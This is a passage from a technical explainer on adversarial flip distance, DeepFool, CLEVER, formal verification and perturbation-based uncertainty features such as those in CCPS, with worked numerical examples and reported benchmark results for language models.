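Y is about 400 times as probable as Z, but the flip distance to Z is half the flip distance to Y. Z's output vector is so far from X's that a step of length 1 in the right direction raises Z's logit by 8 relative to X's. Comparing logit margins alone would wrongly identify Y as the closer class.

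For other norms, only the denominator changes. The max norm of a perturbation is the largest change to any single entry, and its denominator is the sum of the absolute values of the entries of $w_k - w_j$. In the three-class example, the flip distance in this norm is 0.5, and the perturbation (−0.5, 0.5) again achieves it.

The exact formula takes little compute even for a large vocabulary. If a program stores the length of every output vector, it can find the distances from the top token's output vector to all the others with one multiplication by the output matrix. For Llama-3.1-8B, that takes about as much compute as calculating the logits once more.

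The formula can also be used to check the token constraint bound. Liu and colleagues illustrate their bound as a radius within which the top token stays the same, but their tolerance of 1 is too large for that. Reducing the tolerance to 0.32 does not fix this in the three-class example, even though A and B can tie only if the probability vector changes by at least (0.721 − 0.265)/$\sqrt{2}$, or 0.32. The bound is then 0.82, which is still above the flip distance of 0.707. It is too large because it assumes that the probabilities keep changing at the rate they have at $h$, while they change faster closer to the boundary.

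### DeepFool

When the perturbation applies to the input of a deep network, the logits are no longer linear functions of it. The boundaries between classes can curve, so a search may settle on a boundary point that is closer than its neighbours but not the closest overall. Researchers therefore look for upper and lower bounds on the flip distance. The size of any perturbation that changes the top class is an upper bound, since the smallest such perturbation cannot be larger. A lower bound requires showing that no perturbation below a certain size can change the class. A failed attack is not enough, because a better one might succeed.

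DeepFool, the method of Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues, finds an upper bound by applying the linear formula repeatedly:

1. Compute every class's logit and its gradient at the current point.
2. For each rival, divide its logit gap to the original top class by the length of the difference between the two gradients. This is the linear formula with gradients in place of output vectors.
3. Take the rival with the smallest result and move that far in the direction in which it gains fastest on the original top class.
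4. Stop if the top class has changed. Otherwise, repeat from the new point.

The perturbation is the sum of all the steps. For a linear classifier, the first step reaches the nearest boundary exactly.

Suppose a classifier takes one number $x$ as input and has two classes, and the logit gap between them is $x^2 - 4$. The gap is 5 at $x = 3$ and 0 at $x = 2$, so the flip distance from $x = 3$ is 1.

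| Iteration | $x$ | Logit gap | Slope | Length of step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 5 | 6 | 0.833 |
| 2 | 2.167 | 0.694 | 4.33 | 0.160 |
| 3 | 2.006 | 0.026 | 4.01 | 0.006 |

The steps add up to 1 but approach the boundary without crossing it, so Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues multiply the final perturbation by 1.02.

With the opposite curvature, DeepFool can overshoot. If the gap is $4 - x^2$ and the input is $x = 1$, the boundary is again at $x = 2$ and the flip distance is 1. At the input, the gap is 3 and the slope has magnitude 2, so the first step has length 1.5 and lands at $x = 2.5$. The class has changed, so the algorithm stops, and its answer is 50% too large. With more inputs and classes, it can also move toward a part of the boundary that isn't the nearest. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues acknowledge that their method is greedy and isn't guaranteed to find the minimum.

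On real networks, DeepFool usually needed fewer than three iterations. For a Network in Network classifier on CIFAR-10, its average perturbation was 2.3% of the image's norm. An older optimization attack by Szegedy and colleagues gave 2.4% but took more than 50 seconds per image, compared with 1.1 seconds for DeepFool. The fast gradient sign method, which takes a single step using only the signs of the gradient's entries, gave 12%. Part of that difference arises because the researchers used one step size for all images, large enough to fool the network on 90% of them, while DeepFool adapts to each image. For GoogLeNet, a network trained on the large ImageNet collection, DeepFool needed 0.19% of the image's norm.

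A loose upper bound can also misrepresent how training affects a network. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues continued training the CIFAR-10 network on images altered by the fast gradient sign method, and estimated its robustness during this training. DeepFool's estimates showed a loss of robustness after the first pass through the data. The estimates based on the fast gradient sign method did not show this loss, and they exaggerated the effect of the training.

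### Closest flip points

Yousefzadeh and O'Leary (2019), in *Interpreting Neural Networks Using Flip Points*, treat the search as a constrained optimization problem. A flip point is an input at which two classes tie for first place. For the top class $k$ and a rival $j$, a solver minimizes the distance from the original input, subject to $k$ and $j having equal outputs and no other class having a higher one. The flip distance is the smallest of these minimum distances over all rivals. In the three-class example, the closest flip point between A and C is $\sqrt{5}$ away, but it would be 2 away without the condition on B.

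The researchers can add conditions, for example to keep pixel values within their allowed range or restrict a yes-or-no feature to its two values. They also stress that the distance has to be meaningful for the data. If one feature of a loan applicant is income in dollars and another is age in years, an unscaled L2 norm treats a change of one dollar and a change of one year as equally large.

Yousefzadeh and O'Leary's second paper, *Investigating Decision Boundaries of Trained Neural Networks* (2019), compared this method with approximations that take less computation. They trained a 12-layer network to distinguish ships from planes in CIFAR-10, using 200 numbers derived from each image instead of its pixels. The problem is nonconvex, so no solver could guarantee finding the closest point. They tried several solvers and almost always got the same answer, though for fewer than 5% of images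 some solvers found a closer point than others.

A common shortcut is to estimate the distance as the gap between two outputs divided by the length of the gap's gradient, as in the first step of DeepFool. In tests, this estimate was about half the distance to the closest flip point for images very close to the boundary, and sometimes too small by a factor of 20 or more for images farther away. It isn't a lower bound in general, since it gives 1.5 for the curve $4 - x^2$ above, where the true distance is 1.

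The gradient's direction was much more useful than its length. The distance to the boundary along that direction was on average only 1.06 times the distance to the closest flip point. For 7% of the images, however, a line in that direction left the range of valid images before it reached a boundary. The angle between the gradient and the direction of the closest flip point also tended to grow with distance. The 1.06 figure comes from one small network with two classes, so it may not hold for networks with many classes.

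They also tested an attack that maximizes the probability of the wrong class within a fixed distance of the image. With a limit of 0.5, it changed one image's class at a distance of 0.494, although there was a flip point at 0.178. Such an attack does not minimize the perturbation, so the perturbation's size is a poor estimate of the flip distance. Another image was 2.14 from its closest flip point, so an attack with a limit of 0.5 could show at most that the flip distance was greater than 0.5.

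Many newer attacks search directly for the smallest perturbation, and it is hard to tell which comes closest. *AttackBench* (2024) notes that researchers usually test a new attack with their own settings and computing budget, which can favour it over older ones. The benchmark gives every gradient-based attack the same maximum number of passes through the network and scores how close it comes to the best solution. It also found implementation errors that kept many attacks from finding smaller perturbations, or from running at all. A large measured flip distance may therefore result from a weak attack or a programming error rather than a robust network.

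### Lower bounds and CLEVER

One way to obtain a lower bound is to limit how fast the logit gap can shrink. If the gap is 6 and can never change by more than 3 per unit of distance, no perturbation smaller than 2 can close it. The maximum rate of change is called a Lipschitz constant. Writing $L_j$ for the Lipschitz constant of the gap between the top class $k$ and rival $j$, the top class cannot change within a distance of

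$$\min_{j \neq k} \frac{z_k - z_j}{L_j}$$

For a linear output layer, $L_j$ is $\|w_k - w_j\|_2$, and the bound equals the flip distance. For a deep network, multiplying limits for the separate layers gives a valid constant, but it is usually so large that the bound is too small to be useful. A constant that holds only within a ball of radius $R$ around the input can be much smaller, but the guarantee then ends at $R$, even if the ratio is larger.

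Even this local constant is impractical to compute when the input has thousands of dimensions, because it requires finding the steepest gradient anywhere in the ball. Weng, Zhang and colleagues (2018), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, estimate it by sampling. Their method, CLEVER, picks random points in the ball in batches of 1,024, computes the length of the gap's gradient at each point, and keeps the largest value from each batch. After 500 batches, it fits a curve to the 500 values it kept.

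The choice of curve comes from extreme value theory, which describes how the largest of many random values behaves. Under general conditions, the distribution of this value approaches one of three families, and only the reverse Weibull family has an upper limit. The gradient's length has a maximum within the ball, so Weng and colleagues fit a reverse Weibull distribution and use its upper limit as their estimate of $L_j$. The CLEVER score is the resulting ratio, capped at $R$, which was 5 in their experiments. Computing the score for one rival class takes 512,000 gradient calculations per image.

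The score estimates a lower bound but does not guarantee one. If the random points miss a small region with steep gradients, the estimated constant may be too low and the score too high. Successful attacks can expose such errors, because a true lower bound cannot exceed the size of any perturbation that changes the top class.

Weng and colleagues made this comparison for three ImageNet networks, using the L2 norm and the Carlini–Wagner attack. The score exceeded the attack's distance for at most 4% of images with MobileNet and ResNet-50, and for 15% to 25% with Inception-v3, depending on the target class. They note that the differences in those cases were fairly small. The error was larger for a CIFAR-10 network with one hidden layer, where the average score for a flip to the second most probable class was 0.60 but the attack's average distance was only 0.26. The score may still be useful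 for ranking networks, but it should not be used to certify that a particular prediction is safe.

### Formal verification and the spread of flip distances

A complete verifier can prove a lower bound on the flip distance. Given an input, a perturbation size and enough time, it either finds a perturbation within that size that changes the class or proves that none exists. For networks with ReLU activations, which replace negative values with zero, this problem is NP-complete, so the time needed can grow very quickly with network size.

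Bosman, Berger and colleagues, in *Robustness Distributions in Neural Network Verification*, used a verifier to measure how flip distances vary from image to image. For each of 12 fully connected networks trained on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, they studied up to 100 training and 100 test images that the network classified correctly. For each image, they looked for the critical ε, the largest perturbation size in the max norm at which the verifier could prove that the class would not change. This is the flip distance, apart from rounding and unfinished calculations.

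They used a binary search over 200 perturbation sizes, from 0.001 to 0.399 in steps of 0.002, with pixel values ranging from 0 to 1. If the verifier proves that an image is safe at one size, the search moves to larger sizes, and if it finds a successful perturbation, the search moves to smaller ones. Because some queries take very long, the researchers ran two at a time and stopped one whenever the other had made it unnecessary. Even so, each training image took an average of about 3.5 hours of processor time. In 61 of 2,301 cases, unfinished queries left a wider gap between the proven lower bound and the smallest successful perturbation.

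For 11 of the 12 networks, a statistical test did not reject the hypothesis that the critical values follow a log-normal distribution, meaning that their logarithms follow a bell curve. This distribution has a long upper tail, so a few images can have much larger flip distances than the rest and pull up the average. With at most 100 images per sample, the test could easily miss moderate departures from this shape. The log-normal pattern mostly disappeared in networks trained on adversarial examples.

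The spread of flip distances matters when comparing networks, because which network appears more robust can depend on the perturbation size chosen for the test. At a size of 0.012, one network kept its prediction on every training image that it had classified correctly, and another did so on 93%. At 0.04, the first kept its prediction on 49% and the second on 66%.

Images with relatively large flip distances in one network also tended to have relatively large ones in other networks. The average rank correlation between pairs of networks was 0.55 for training images and 0.39 for test images. Flip distance therefore depends partly on the image and partly on the network. For larger networks trained on CIFAR-10 and on traffic signs, Bosman and colleagues found that complete verification required too much computation to give dependable distributions of flip distance.

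### Directional flip distance in CCPS

CCPS measures the distance to a flip along a single direction. For each token of an answer, Khanmohammadi and colleagues take the gradient of the token's negative log-probability with respect to the final hidden state and divide it by its length. This gives a unit vector $d$ in the direction in which the token's log-probability initially falls fastest. They then move the hidden state along $d$ in five equal steps, to distances of 4, 8, 12, 16 and 20, without recomputing $d$, and compute the logits at each. Epsilon-to-flip is the smallest of these distances at which the top token has changed. Perturbation energy is the sum of the log-probability losses at the same five steps.

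Without the grid, the distance along $d$ has an exact formula. The logit of rival $j$ gains on that of the emitted token $k$ at the constant rate $(w_j - w_k) \cdot d$, so if $k$ is the top token, the first flip occurs at

$$\min_{j} \frac{z_k - z_j}{(w_j - w_k) \cdot d}$$

where the minimum includes only rivals with a positive rate. The rate can never exceed $\|w_j - w_k\|_2$, the denominator in the formula for the flip distance. The directional flip distance is therefore never smaller than the flip distance, and it equals the flip distance only if $d$ points straight at the nearest boundary.

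In the three-class example, $d$ is (−0.740, 0.673). Moving along $d$ closes the gap between A and B at a rate of 1.413, so they tie after a distance of 0.708. The flip distance is 0.707. The two distances are nearly equal because C has very little probability. With only two classes they would be identical, since the gradient would be a multiple of the difference between the two output vectors.

With more classes, the gradient is a mixture of the directions towards all rivals, weighted by their probabilities. An improbable rival therefore contributes little to the gradient, even if it is the nearest. In the example with X, Y and Z, $d$ is (0.9998, 0.0198), which points almost exactly towards the boundary with Y. Along $d$, the top token changes to Y at a distance of 2, although the boundary with Z is only 1 away in another direction.

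The next table compares the exact distances with the value the CCPS grid would give. The last two rows come from the earlier example with 1,000 tokens.

| Prediction | Flip distance | Directional flip distance | Epsilon-to-flip on the CCPS grid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three classes, original | 0.707 | 0.708 | 4 |
| Three classes, altered | 0.171 | 0.171 | 4 |
| X, Y and Z | 1 | 2.00 | 4 |
| 1,000 tokens, uncertain | 0.007 | 0.010 | 4 |
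| 1,000 tokens, confident | 7.07 | 10.0 | 12 |

Because the grid points are 4 apart, epsilon-to-flip can exceed the directional flip distance by almost 4. The first four predictions get the same value, although their directional distances differ by a factor of up to 200. In a real language model, epsilon-to-flip is almost constant if most flips occur at distances below 4, but it still sorts predictions into five groups if the distances are spread between 0 and 20.

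The logits are linear in the final hidden state, so multiplying the output matrix by $d$ once gives the rate at which every logit changes. The formula then gives the exact directional distance, so the grid isn't needed to save computation. The same rates also give the logits at any step without multiplying by the matrix again. The flip distance itself would take about one more multiplication by the matrix.

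A fixed maximum of 20 is also larger relative to the hidden state in some models than in others. If one model's hidden states are twice as long as another's and its output vectors half as long, the two models have identical logits, but all flip distances are twice as large in the first. Dividing the distance by the length of the hidden state, as Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues do with images, would remove this effect. Khanmohammadi and colleagues used the same grid for all four language models and warn that the maximum and the number of steps may need adjusting for other models or tasks.

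Sometimes no flip occurs by a distance of 20. If the emitted token was the top token and the gradient is not zero, a flip must occur farther along the line. The output vectors gain on the emitted token at a probability-weighted average rate equal to the Jacobian norm, so at least one rival must be gaining. The flip distance is therefore more than 20, but the definition of epsilon-to-flip does not specify a number for this case. Recording 20 would confuse it with a flip at the last step, and recording 0 would make a very stable prediction look very unstable. A sensible choice is to record 20 with a separate flag that no flip occurred.

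CCPS already has a feature that could serve as this flag. At each step it records 1 if the top token differs from the original one and 0 otherwise, and it gives its classifier the minimum, maximum, mean and standard deviation of these five values. A maximum of 0 means that no flip occurred. The mean identifies the step of the first flip, because the region where one token is on top is convex and a straight line that leaves it cannot return. A mean of 0.6 must therefore come from values of 1 at 12, 16 and 20. This inference would not hold for perturbations of the input, where Yousefzadeh and O'Leary found lines that crossed the boundary several times.

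A model that samples its output can emit a token other than the top token. Khanmohammadi and colleagues describe epsilon-to-flip in two ways that disagree in this case. In their main text, it is the size needed to change the top token from the emitted token to another, which would be 0 because the top token is already different. In their list of features, it is the size needed to change the top token, whatever that token is. Under this second definition, there may be no flip at any distance. If the model in the three-class example had emitted B, the walk would lower B's logit and raise A's, so A would stay on top.

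CCPS records whether the emitted token was originally the top token, so its classifier can distinguish the cases where it was not. These cases should be rare in the open-ended experiments because the models used greedy decoding, which always selects the top token.

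## Perturbation energy as a cumulative drop in log-probability

Perturbation energy is the total log-probability that a class loses over a series of increasingly large perturbations. For a hidden state $h$, a direction $d$ of length 1 and step sizes $\epsilon_1 < \dots < \epsilon_S$, the perturbation energy of class $k$ is

$$E_k = \sum_{s=1}^{S} \bigl[\log p_k(h) - \log p_k(h + \epsilon_s d)\bigr]$$

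Each term compares a perturbed state with the original state, not with the state at the previous step. Dividing the sum by $S$ gives the average drop. In CCPS, $d$ is the direction in which the emitted token's log-probability initially falls fastest, and the step sizes are 4, 8, 12, 16 and 20.

The three-class example needs smaller steps, because A loses its lead to B after a distance of only 0.71. With steps of 0.4, 0.8, 1.2, 1.6 and 2.0 in the same kind of direction, the perturbation energy of A is about 4.38:

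| Step size | Probability of A | Drop in log-probability | Step size × Jacobian norm | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 0.60 | 0.19 | 0.16 | 0.03 |
| 0.8 | 0.45 | 0.46 | 0.32 | 0.15 |
| 1.2 | 0.32 | 0.81 | 0.47 | 0.34 |
| 1.6 | 0.21 | 1.23 | 0.63 | 0.59 |
| 2.0 | 0.13 | 1.70 | 0.79 | 0.91 |
| Total | | 4.38 | 2.37 | 2.02 |

The change of top class between 0.4 and 0.8 has no special effect on the sum. A had already lost 0.19 in log-probability before the change and kept losing more afterwards. In the altered example, where A's output vector is (3, −4), the same step sizes give a sum of 28.8, more than six times as large.

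### Names and normalization

Khanmohammadi and colleagues call the feature "Perturbation Energy Integral" in their main text and "Perturbation-Effect Integration" in their list of features, and shorten both to PEI. The list describes it as the "total normalized drop" in the token's log-probability over all steps, but gives no formula and doesn't specify the divisor. In *Grounded or Guessing?*, Khanmohammadi, Miahi and colleagues (2026) rerun CCPS on models that take images as well as text. They use the name "Perturbation Energy Integral" and describe a cumulative normalized drop, again without specifying the divisor. To reproduce the exact numbers, a reader would have to look for the divisor in the code released with CCPS.

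Several divisors would fit the description. Dividing the total of 4.38 by the number of steps gives an average drop of 0.88 per step. Dividing it by the sum of the step sizes, 6, gives a drop of 0.73 per unit of distance, which is in the same units as the Jacobian norm. Neither choice affects how predictions rank, as long as every prediction has the same steps.

Dividing the drop by the size of the original log-probability would change the ranking a great deal, because the most confident predictions would tend to get the highest values, as if they were the most fragile. A token with probability 0.998 has a log-probability of about −0.002, so the division would multiply its drop by about 500. At probability 0.73, the multiplier would be only about 3.

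The word "integral" suggests another version, the area under the curve of the drop in log-probability against distance. Multiplying the sum in the example by the spacing of 0.4 gives 1.75, but the true area from 0 to 2 is about 1.40. This estimate is too high because it uses the drop at the far end of each interval, where the drop is largest. More steps over the same range would reduce the error.

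If the divisor is a constant, the feature adds no information, because CCPS also records the mean drop over the five steps and the undivided sum is five times that mean. Including the feature could still make the classifier easier to train.

### Convexity and the lower bound

Each drop in the table is larger than the step size times the Jacobian norm. This always holds with a linear output layer. The negative log-probability of class $k$ is the logarithm of the sum of exponentials of the logits, minus the logit $w_k \cdot h$. The logit is linear in $h$, so all the curvature comes from the first term. Along the line $h + td$, the second derivative of that term in $t$ is the variance of $w_j \cdot d$ over the classes, weighted by their probabilities at that point. A variance cannot be negative, so the negative log-probability is convex and its slope along the line never decreases.

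A convex function never falls below its tangent. At $h$, the tangent in direction $d$ has a slope equal to the Jacobian norm, because $d$ is the direction of steepest increase. A step of size $\epsilon$ therefore costs at least $\epsilon$ times the Jacobian norm, and adding up the steps gives

$$E_k \geq \|\nabla_h \log p_k\|_2 \sum_{s=1}^{S} \epsilon_s$$

In the example, the bound is 0.394 × 6, or 2.37. On the CCPS grid, the step sizes add up to 60, so the undivided sum is at least 60 times the Jacobian norm.

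The difference between the drop and the bound comes from the curvature, and it has a simple exact value. Write $p_j$ for the original probability of class $j$, $q_j$ for its probability after a step of size $\epsilon$, and $\mu$ for the original average output vector. Then for every class

$$\log p_j - \log q_j = -\epsilon\,(w_j - \mu) \cdot d + R$$

The remainder $R$ is the same for every class, because it comes from the logarithm of the sum, which all classes share. Averaging both sides with the original probabilities gives the KL divergence on the left and only $R$ on the right, because the linear terms cancel as they did for the input Fisher information. For the chosen class, the linear term is $\epsilon$ times the Jacobian norm, so

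$$\log p_k - \log q_k = \epsilon\,\|\nabla_h \log p_k\|_2 + \mathrm{KL}(p \,\|\, q)$$

At the last step of the example, the two parts are 0.79 and 0.91. The first measures how fast the chosen class was losing log-probability at the start, and the second measures how far the whole distribution has moved. For very small steps, the KL divergence is proportional to the square of the step size, so the first part dominates and perturbation energy gives little information beyond the Jacobian norm.

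CCPS also records the Jacobian norm and the mean of this KL divergence over the five steps. Apart from rounding, the undivided perturbation energy equals 60 times the Jacobian norm plus 5 times the mean KL divergence. The perturbation energy feature therefore combines these two other features in fixed proportions.

### Where the bound fails

The proof requires the logits to be linear in the perturbed vector. If a normalization layer comes between the perturbation and the output vectors, the bound can fail badly. Suppose the model in the three-class example rescales every hidden state to length $\sqrt{5}$ before computing the logits. The vector (2, 1) already has that length, so the original probabilities don't change. The Jacobian norm becomes 0.368, and the direction of steepest fall is now perpendicular to $h$, since changing only the length of $h$ has no effect.

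After a step of 20 in that direction, the bound would require a drop of at least 7.36, but the actual drop is 2.82. With longer steps, the drop approaches a limit of about 3.02. Rescaling keeps the logits within a fixed range, so the drop cannot grow indefinitely, whereas a convex function that starts to rise must keep rising at least as fast.

Perturbing an input or an earlier layer can break the bound in another way. In the one-input classifier used above to illustrate DeepFool, the top class leads by $x^2 - 4$. At $x = 3$ the lead is 5, and decreasing $x$ lowers it fastest. A step of 6 in that direction reaches $x = -3$, where the lead is 5 again, so the drop is zero even though the gradient at $x = 3$ is nonzero. A slightly longer step makes the class more probable than it was at $x = 3$, so the drop is negative and reduces the sum.

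With a linear output layer and a nonzero gradient, every drop along $d$ is positive. A negative value would mean that a normalization layer follows the perturbed vector, the program has the wrong sign for the gradient, or rounding errors are larger than the drop.

### Maximum size and number of steps

Convexity also explains why the largest steps contribute most of the sum. The drop per unit of distance never decreases along the line, so a step five times as large produces a drop at least five times as large. With five equally spaced steps, the last contributes at least a third of the total, the last two at least 60%, and the first at most a fifteenth. In the example above, the last step contributes 39%.

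Far from the starting point, the drop has little to do with the initial slope. Once one rival $j$ has nearly all the probability, the drop at distance $t$ is approximately

$$t\,(w_j - w_k) \cdot d + \log p_j(h)$$

The first part grows in proportion to distance, at the rate at which the rival's logit gains on the chosen class's. The second part does not change with distance, and only this part depends on the rival's original probability. If the grid extends far enough, the ranking of predictions therefore depends mostly on how far apart the output vectors are along $d$.

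The following predictions each have two classes. P has a small logit margin, while Q and R have large margins but the output vectors of their two classes are farther apart than P's.

| | P | Q | R |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logit margin | 1 | 6 | 6 |
| Distance between output vectors | 1 | 1.25 | 2 |
| Probability of top class | 0.73 | 0.998 | 0.998 |
| Flip distance | 1 | 4.8 | 3 |
| Perturbation energy, five steps up to 2 | 2.62 | 0.06 | 0.22 |
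| Perturbation energy, five steps up to 20 | 53.5 | 46.3 | 90.1 |
| Drop after a single step of 20 | 18.7 | 19.0 | 34.0 |

P appears by far the most sensitive with steps up to 2, but R does with steps up to 20, although its flip distance is three times that of P. This is because the drop for R overtakes the drop for P at a distance of about 4.7, and the later steps contribute more to the total than the earlier ones.

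The number of steps can also change whether P or Q has the higher score. With a single step of 20, the drop is slightly larger for Q than for P, but with five steps up to the same maximum, the sum is larger for P. Extra steps put more weight on short distances, where P loses log-probability and Q hardly changes. They also increase the sum itself, so comparing results from grids with different numbers of steps requires at least dividing each sum by its number of steps.

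If the maximum perturbation is small, rounding can hide its effect. Khanmohammadi and colleagues ran their experiments in bfloat16, a number format that keeps only about two or three significant decimal digits. Between 16 and 32, neighbouring bfloat16 values are 0.125 apart, so if a program stores logits of that size in this format, a very small perturbation may leave them all unchanged. Large perturbations avoid this, but they move the hidden state far from any that the model would normally produce, and they make the energy depend mostly on what happens after the top token has changed.

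### Meanings of "energy"

Perturbation energy in CCPS is the sum of differences in log-probability, without squaring them. Energy in signal processing is instead the sum of a signal's squared values. The CCPS feature also does not measure the squared length of the perturbation, and perturbations of the same length can give very different totals.

*Why Training-Free Token Reduction Collapses* (Yang, 2026) uses the term "perturbation energy" for a squared quantity. The paper studies image transformers that save compute by merging or discarding tokens, chosen by importance or similarity scores. It defines total perturbation energy as the expected squared change in a score, summed over all scores. Halving a small perturbation divides this quantity by about four, but divides the drop in log-probability by only about two.

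Perturbation energy also differs from the energy in energy-based models. These models give each possible outcome a number called its energy, and an outcome's probability is proportional to the exponential of minus its energy. A softmax classifier fits this form if the energy of a class is minus its logit. In the three-class example, a step of 2 raises A's energy by 1.48 but lowers its log-probability by 1.70. The other 0.22 comes from an increase in the logarithm of the sum of the exponentials of all three logits. Perturbation energy adds up the full drops in log-probability, so it is not the sum of the changes in A's energy.

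### Sums over sizes and over tokens

Perturbation energy is a sum over perturbation sizes for a single token. An answer with ten tokens therefore has ten perturbation energies, and how to combine them is a separate choice. CCPS perturbs the final hidden state of each token in turn and keeps the preceding text as the model wrote it, so perturbing one token does not affect the others.

Adding up perturbation energy over a whole answer would make long answers look less stable, because thirty tokens with an energy of 1 each would have the same total as a single token with an energy of 30. An average would remove the effect of length, but it could hide one fragile token among many stable ones. This would matter if that token were the name or number that decided whether the answer was right.

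In CCPS, the answer to a multiple-choice question is one letter, so there is nothing to combine. For open-ended answers of up to 30 tokens, Khanmohammadi and colleagues instead pass the sequence of feature vectors, with 75 features per token, to a small convolutional network. Its first layer processes three neighbouring tokens at a time. After a second convolution, the network keeps each learned feature's largest value across the answer, so a single unusual token can still affect the result.

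### A one-step version for locating reasoning errors

Wen, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Uncertainty Localization in LLM Reasoning via Embedding Perturbations*, use a single drop per token to find the places where a model's reasoning is likely to go wrong. They perturb the token embeddings, the vectors that enter the first layer, for the question and the response at once. Writing $H$ for all the embeddings, they first add up the log-probabilities of all the tokens in the response:

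$$\mathcal{F}(H) = \sum_t \log p(x_t \mid H_{1:t-1})$$

They then change every entry of every embedding by $\alpha = 0.0001$, in whichever direction lowers this total, and measure the drop for each token:

$$\hat{H} = H - \alpha\,\mathrm{sgn}\bigl(\nabla_H \mathcal{F}(H)\bigr)$$

$$\mathrm{Pert}(x_t) = \log p(x_t \mid H_{1:t-1}) - \log p(x_t \mid \hat{H}_{1:t-1})$$

This score is one term of the perturbation energy sum, computed with a different kind of perturbation. The direction lowers the probability of the whole response, so an individual token can become more probable and get a negative score. The perturbation also passes through every layer, so the convexity bound does not apply. Because $\alpha$ is so small, the score depends mainly on the gradient, which makes it closer to a Jacobian norm than to the perturbation energy in CCPS, where the steps are large enough for curvature to matter.

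Wen and colleagues also test random perturbations. They add Gaussian noise with standard deviation $\sigma = 0.001$ to every embedding entry, repeat this 20 times, and take the variance of each token's log-probability. To first order, this variance is $\sigma^2$ times the squared Jacobian norm with respect to the preceding embeddings, so it estimates a Jacobian norm using only forward passes.

The main example is a puzzle about football players who swap positions. Llama-3.1-8B wrote that Claire "is now left midfielder" when the correct answer was "right midfielder". "Left" had a probability of 0.773, which fell to 0.696 under one random perturbation, while "right" rose from 0.222 to 0.295. Elsewhere, the model began a sentence with "At", which had a probability of only 0.252 and so would seem more doubtful than "left" if judged by probability alone. But the same kind of perturbation lowered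 it only to 0.248. The alternatives, "After" and "Now", led to sentences with the same meaning.

For the main experiment, Wen and colleagues collected 300 responses with reasoning errors from each of three models on each of two benchmarks, MATH (mathematics problems) and BIG-Bench Hard (logic puzzles). GPT-5.6 identified the first wrong sentence in each response, and a human inspector who checked 180 cases agreed in 93.9% of them. Each method scored every sentence, and they counted how often the first wrong sentence was in the top 10%. The perturbation methods gave each sentence the score of its highest-scoring token.

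The table includes three baselines. The first is the negative log-probability of the least likely token in the sentence. The second, TokUR, perturbs the model's weights instead of the embeddings. The third, CCP, is a probability-based method that discounts alternatives with the same meaning.

| Model and task | Negative log-probability | TokUR | CCP | Random perturbation | Adversarial perturbation |
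|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, mathematics | 19% | 27% | 20% | 40% | 45% |
| Qwen-2.5-7B, mathematics | 21% | 26% | 31% | 33% | 35% |
| Mistral-7B, mathematics | 16% | 28% | 21% | 31% | 34% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, logic | 21% | 27% | 27% | 33% | 42% |
| Qwen-2.5-7B, logic | 27% | 29% | 30% | 38% | 40% |
| Mistral-7B, logic | 15% | 25% | 20% | 28% | 35% |

The adversarial score found the most errors in all six settings. Its lead was large for Llama but small for Qwen in mathematics, where it was four percentage points ahead of CCP with a 95% margin of error of about 5.7 points. When each method could flag 20% of the sentences, the lead over CCP for Qwen shrank to two or three points. Random guessing would do better than 10% on short responses, because the researchers always flagged at least one sentence, which is 20% of a five-sentence response.

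They then tried two newer models, gpt-oss-20b and Qwen3.5-27B, on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions. The adversarial score placed 32% and 36% of first errors in the top 10% of sentences, compared with 23% and 30% for CCP, the best baseline. With only 100 responses per model, these leads are less certain.

A wrong step is an imperfect sign of uncertainty, since a model can be confidently wrong or right by luck. Wen and colleagues therefore also looked for correct sentences that the model might get wrong on another attempt. They used each score to flag the top 10% of sentences in fully correct responses, had the model regenerate each flagged sentence ten times from the same preceding text, and recorded the highest error rate in each response. For Llama on mathematics, this rate averaged 31% with the adversarial score and 23% with TokUR. For Qwen, the averages were 22% and 14%.

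In another test, GPT-5.6 checked the flagged sentences and the original model used the feedback to revise its response. On 100 precalculus problems, Llama's accuracy was 43% with majority voting alone. Adding feedback on the top 10% of sentences raised it to 51% when the adversarial score ranked the sentences and 46% when TokUR did. Ranking by negative log-probability left accuracy at 43%, so access to GPT-5.6 alone did not produce the gain.

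The adversarial score takes one forward and one backward pass for the whole response. On Llama, this used about 3 GB of extra memory and added 0.28 seconds to an average generation time of 12.79 seconds. The random version took 0.90 seconds, and increasing the number of noise samples from 20 to 40 barely changed its accuracy.

The method did much worse at finding false claims in biographies of celebrities. Both perturbation scores had AUROCs between 0.58 and 0.68, while a method that compares several sampled responses reached 0.78 to 0.89. Wen and colleagues suggest that invented facts often depend only weakly on the preceding text. If so, perturbing that text would barely change their probability, and the invented facts would look stable.

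They also caution that the scores rank sentences within one response and do not estimate the probability of an error. A high score for one response may be ordinary for another, so using a fixed threshold across questions could be misleading.

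## Where the three measures agree and disagree

With two classes and a linear output layer, all three measures depend on just two properties of a prediction, the top class's probability $p$ and the distance $D$ between the two output vectors. The Jacobian norm of the top class is

$$(1-p)\,D$$

The logit margin is $\log\frac{p}{1-p}$, so the flip distance is

$$\frac{1}{D}\,\log\frac{p}{1-p}$$

The directional flip distance has the same value. A step of size $\epsilon$ towards the boundary lowers the top class's log-probability by

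$$\log\bigl(p + (1-p)\,e^{\epsilon D}\bigr)$$

and the perturbation energy is the sum of these losses over all the steps.

If two predictions have the same $D$, all three measures rank the more confident one as more stable. If they have the same $p$, all three rank the one with the smaller $D$ as more stable. The measures can disagree only when the more confident prediction also has the larger $D$. The energies below use steps of 0.2, 0.4, 0.6, 0.8 and 1.

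| $p$ | $D$ | Jacobian norm | Flip distance | Perturbation energy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 10 | 1.0 | 0.22 | 19.5 |
| 0.9 | 4 | 0.4 | 0.55 | 4.2 |
| 0.6 | 1 | 0.4 | 0.41 | 1.5 |
| 0.51 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.08 | 0.8 |

The prediction with $p = 0.9$ and $D = 10$ is less stable than the one with $p = 0.6$ by all three measures, so the probability alone would be misleading. Its logit margin is about five times as large, but its output vectors are ten times as far apart, so a step of 0.22 is enough to flip it.

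With $D = 4$ instead, the confident prediction has the same Jacobian norm as the one with $p = 0.6$. It takes a longer step to flip, but the log-probability of its original top class falls further at every step size. For both predictions, this log-probability initially falls at a rate of 0.4 per unit of distance. The rate rises towards $D$ as the top class becomes less likely, and $D$ is 4 for the confident prediction and 1 for the other. Which prediction is more sensitive therefore depends on whether one cares about which class is on top or how probable that class is.

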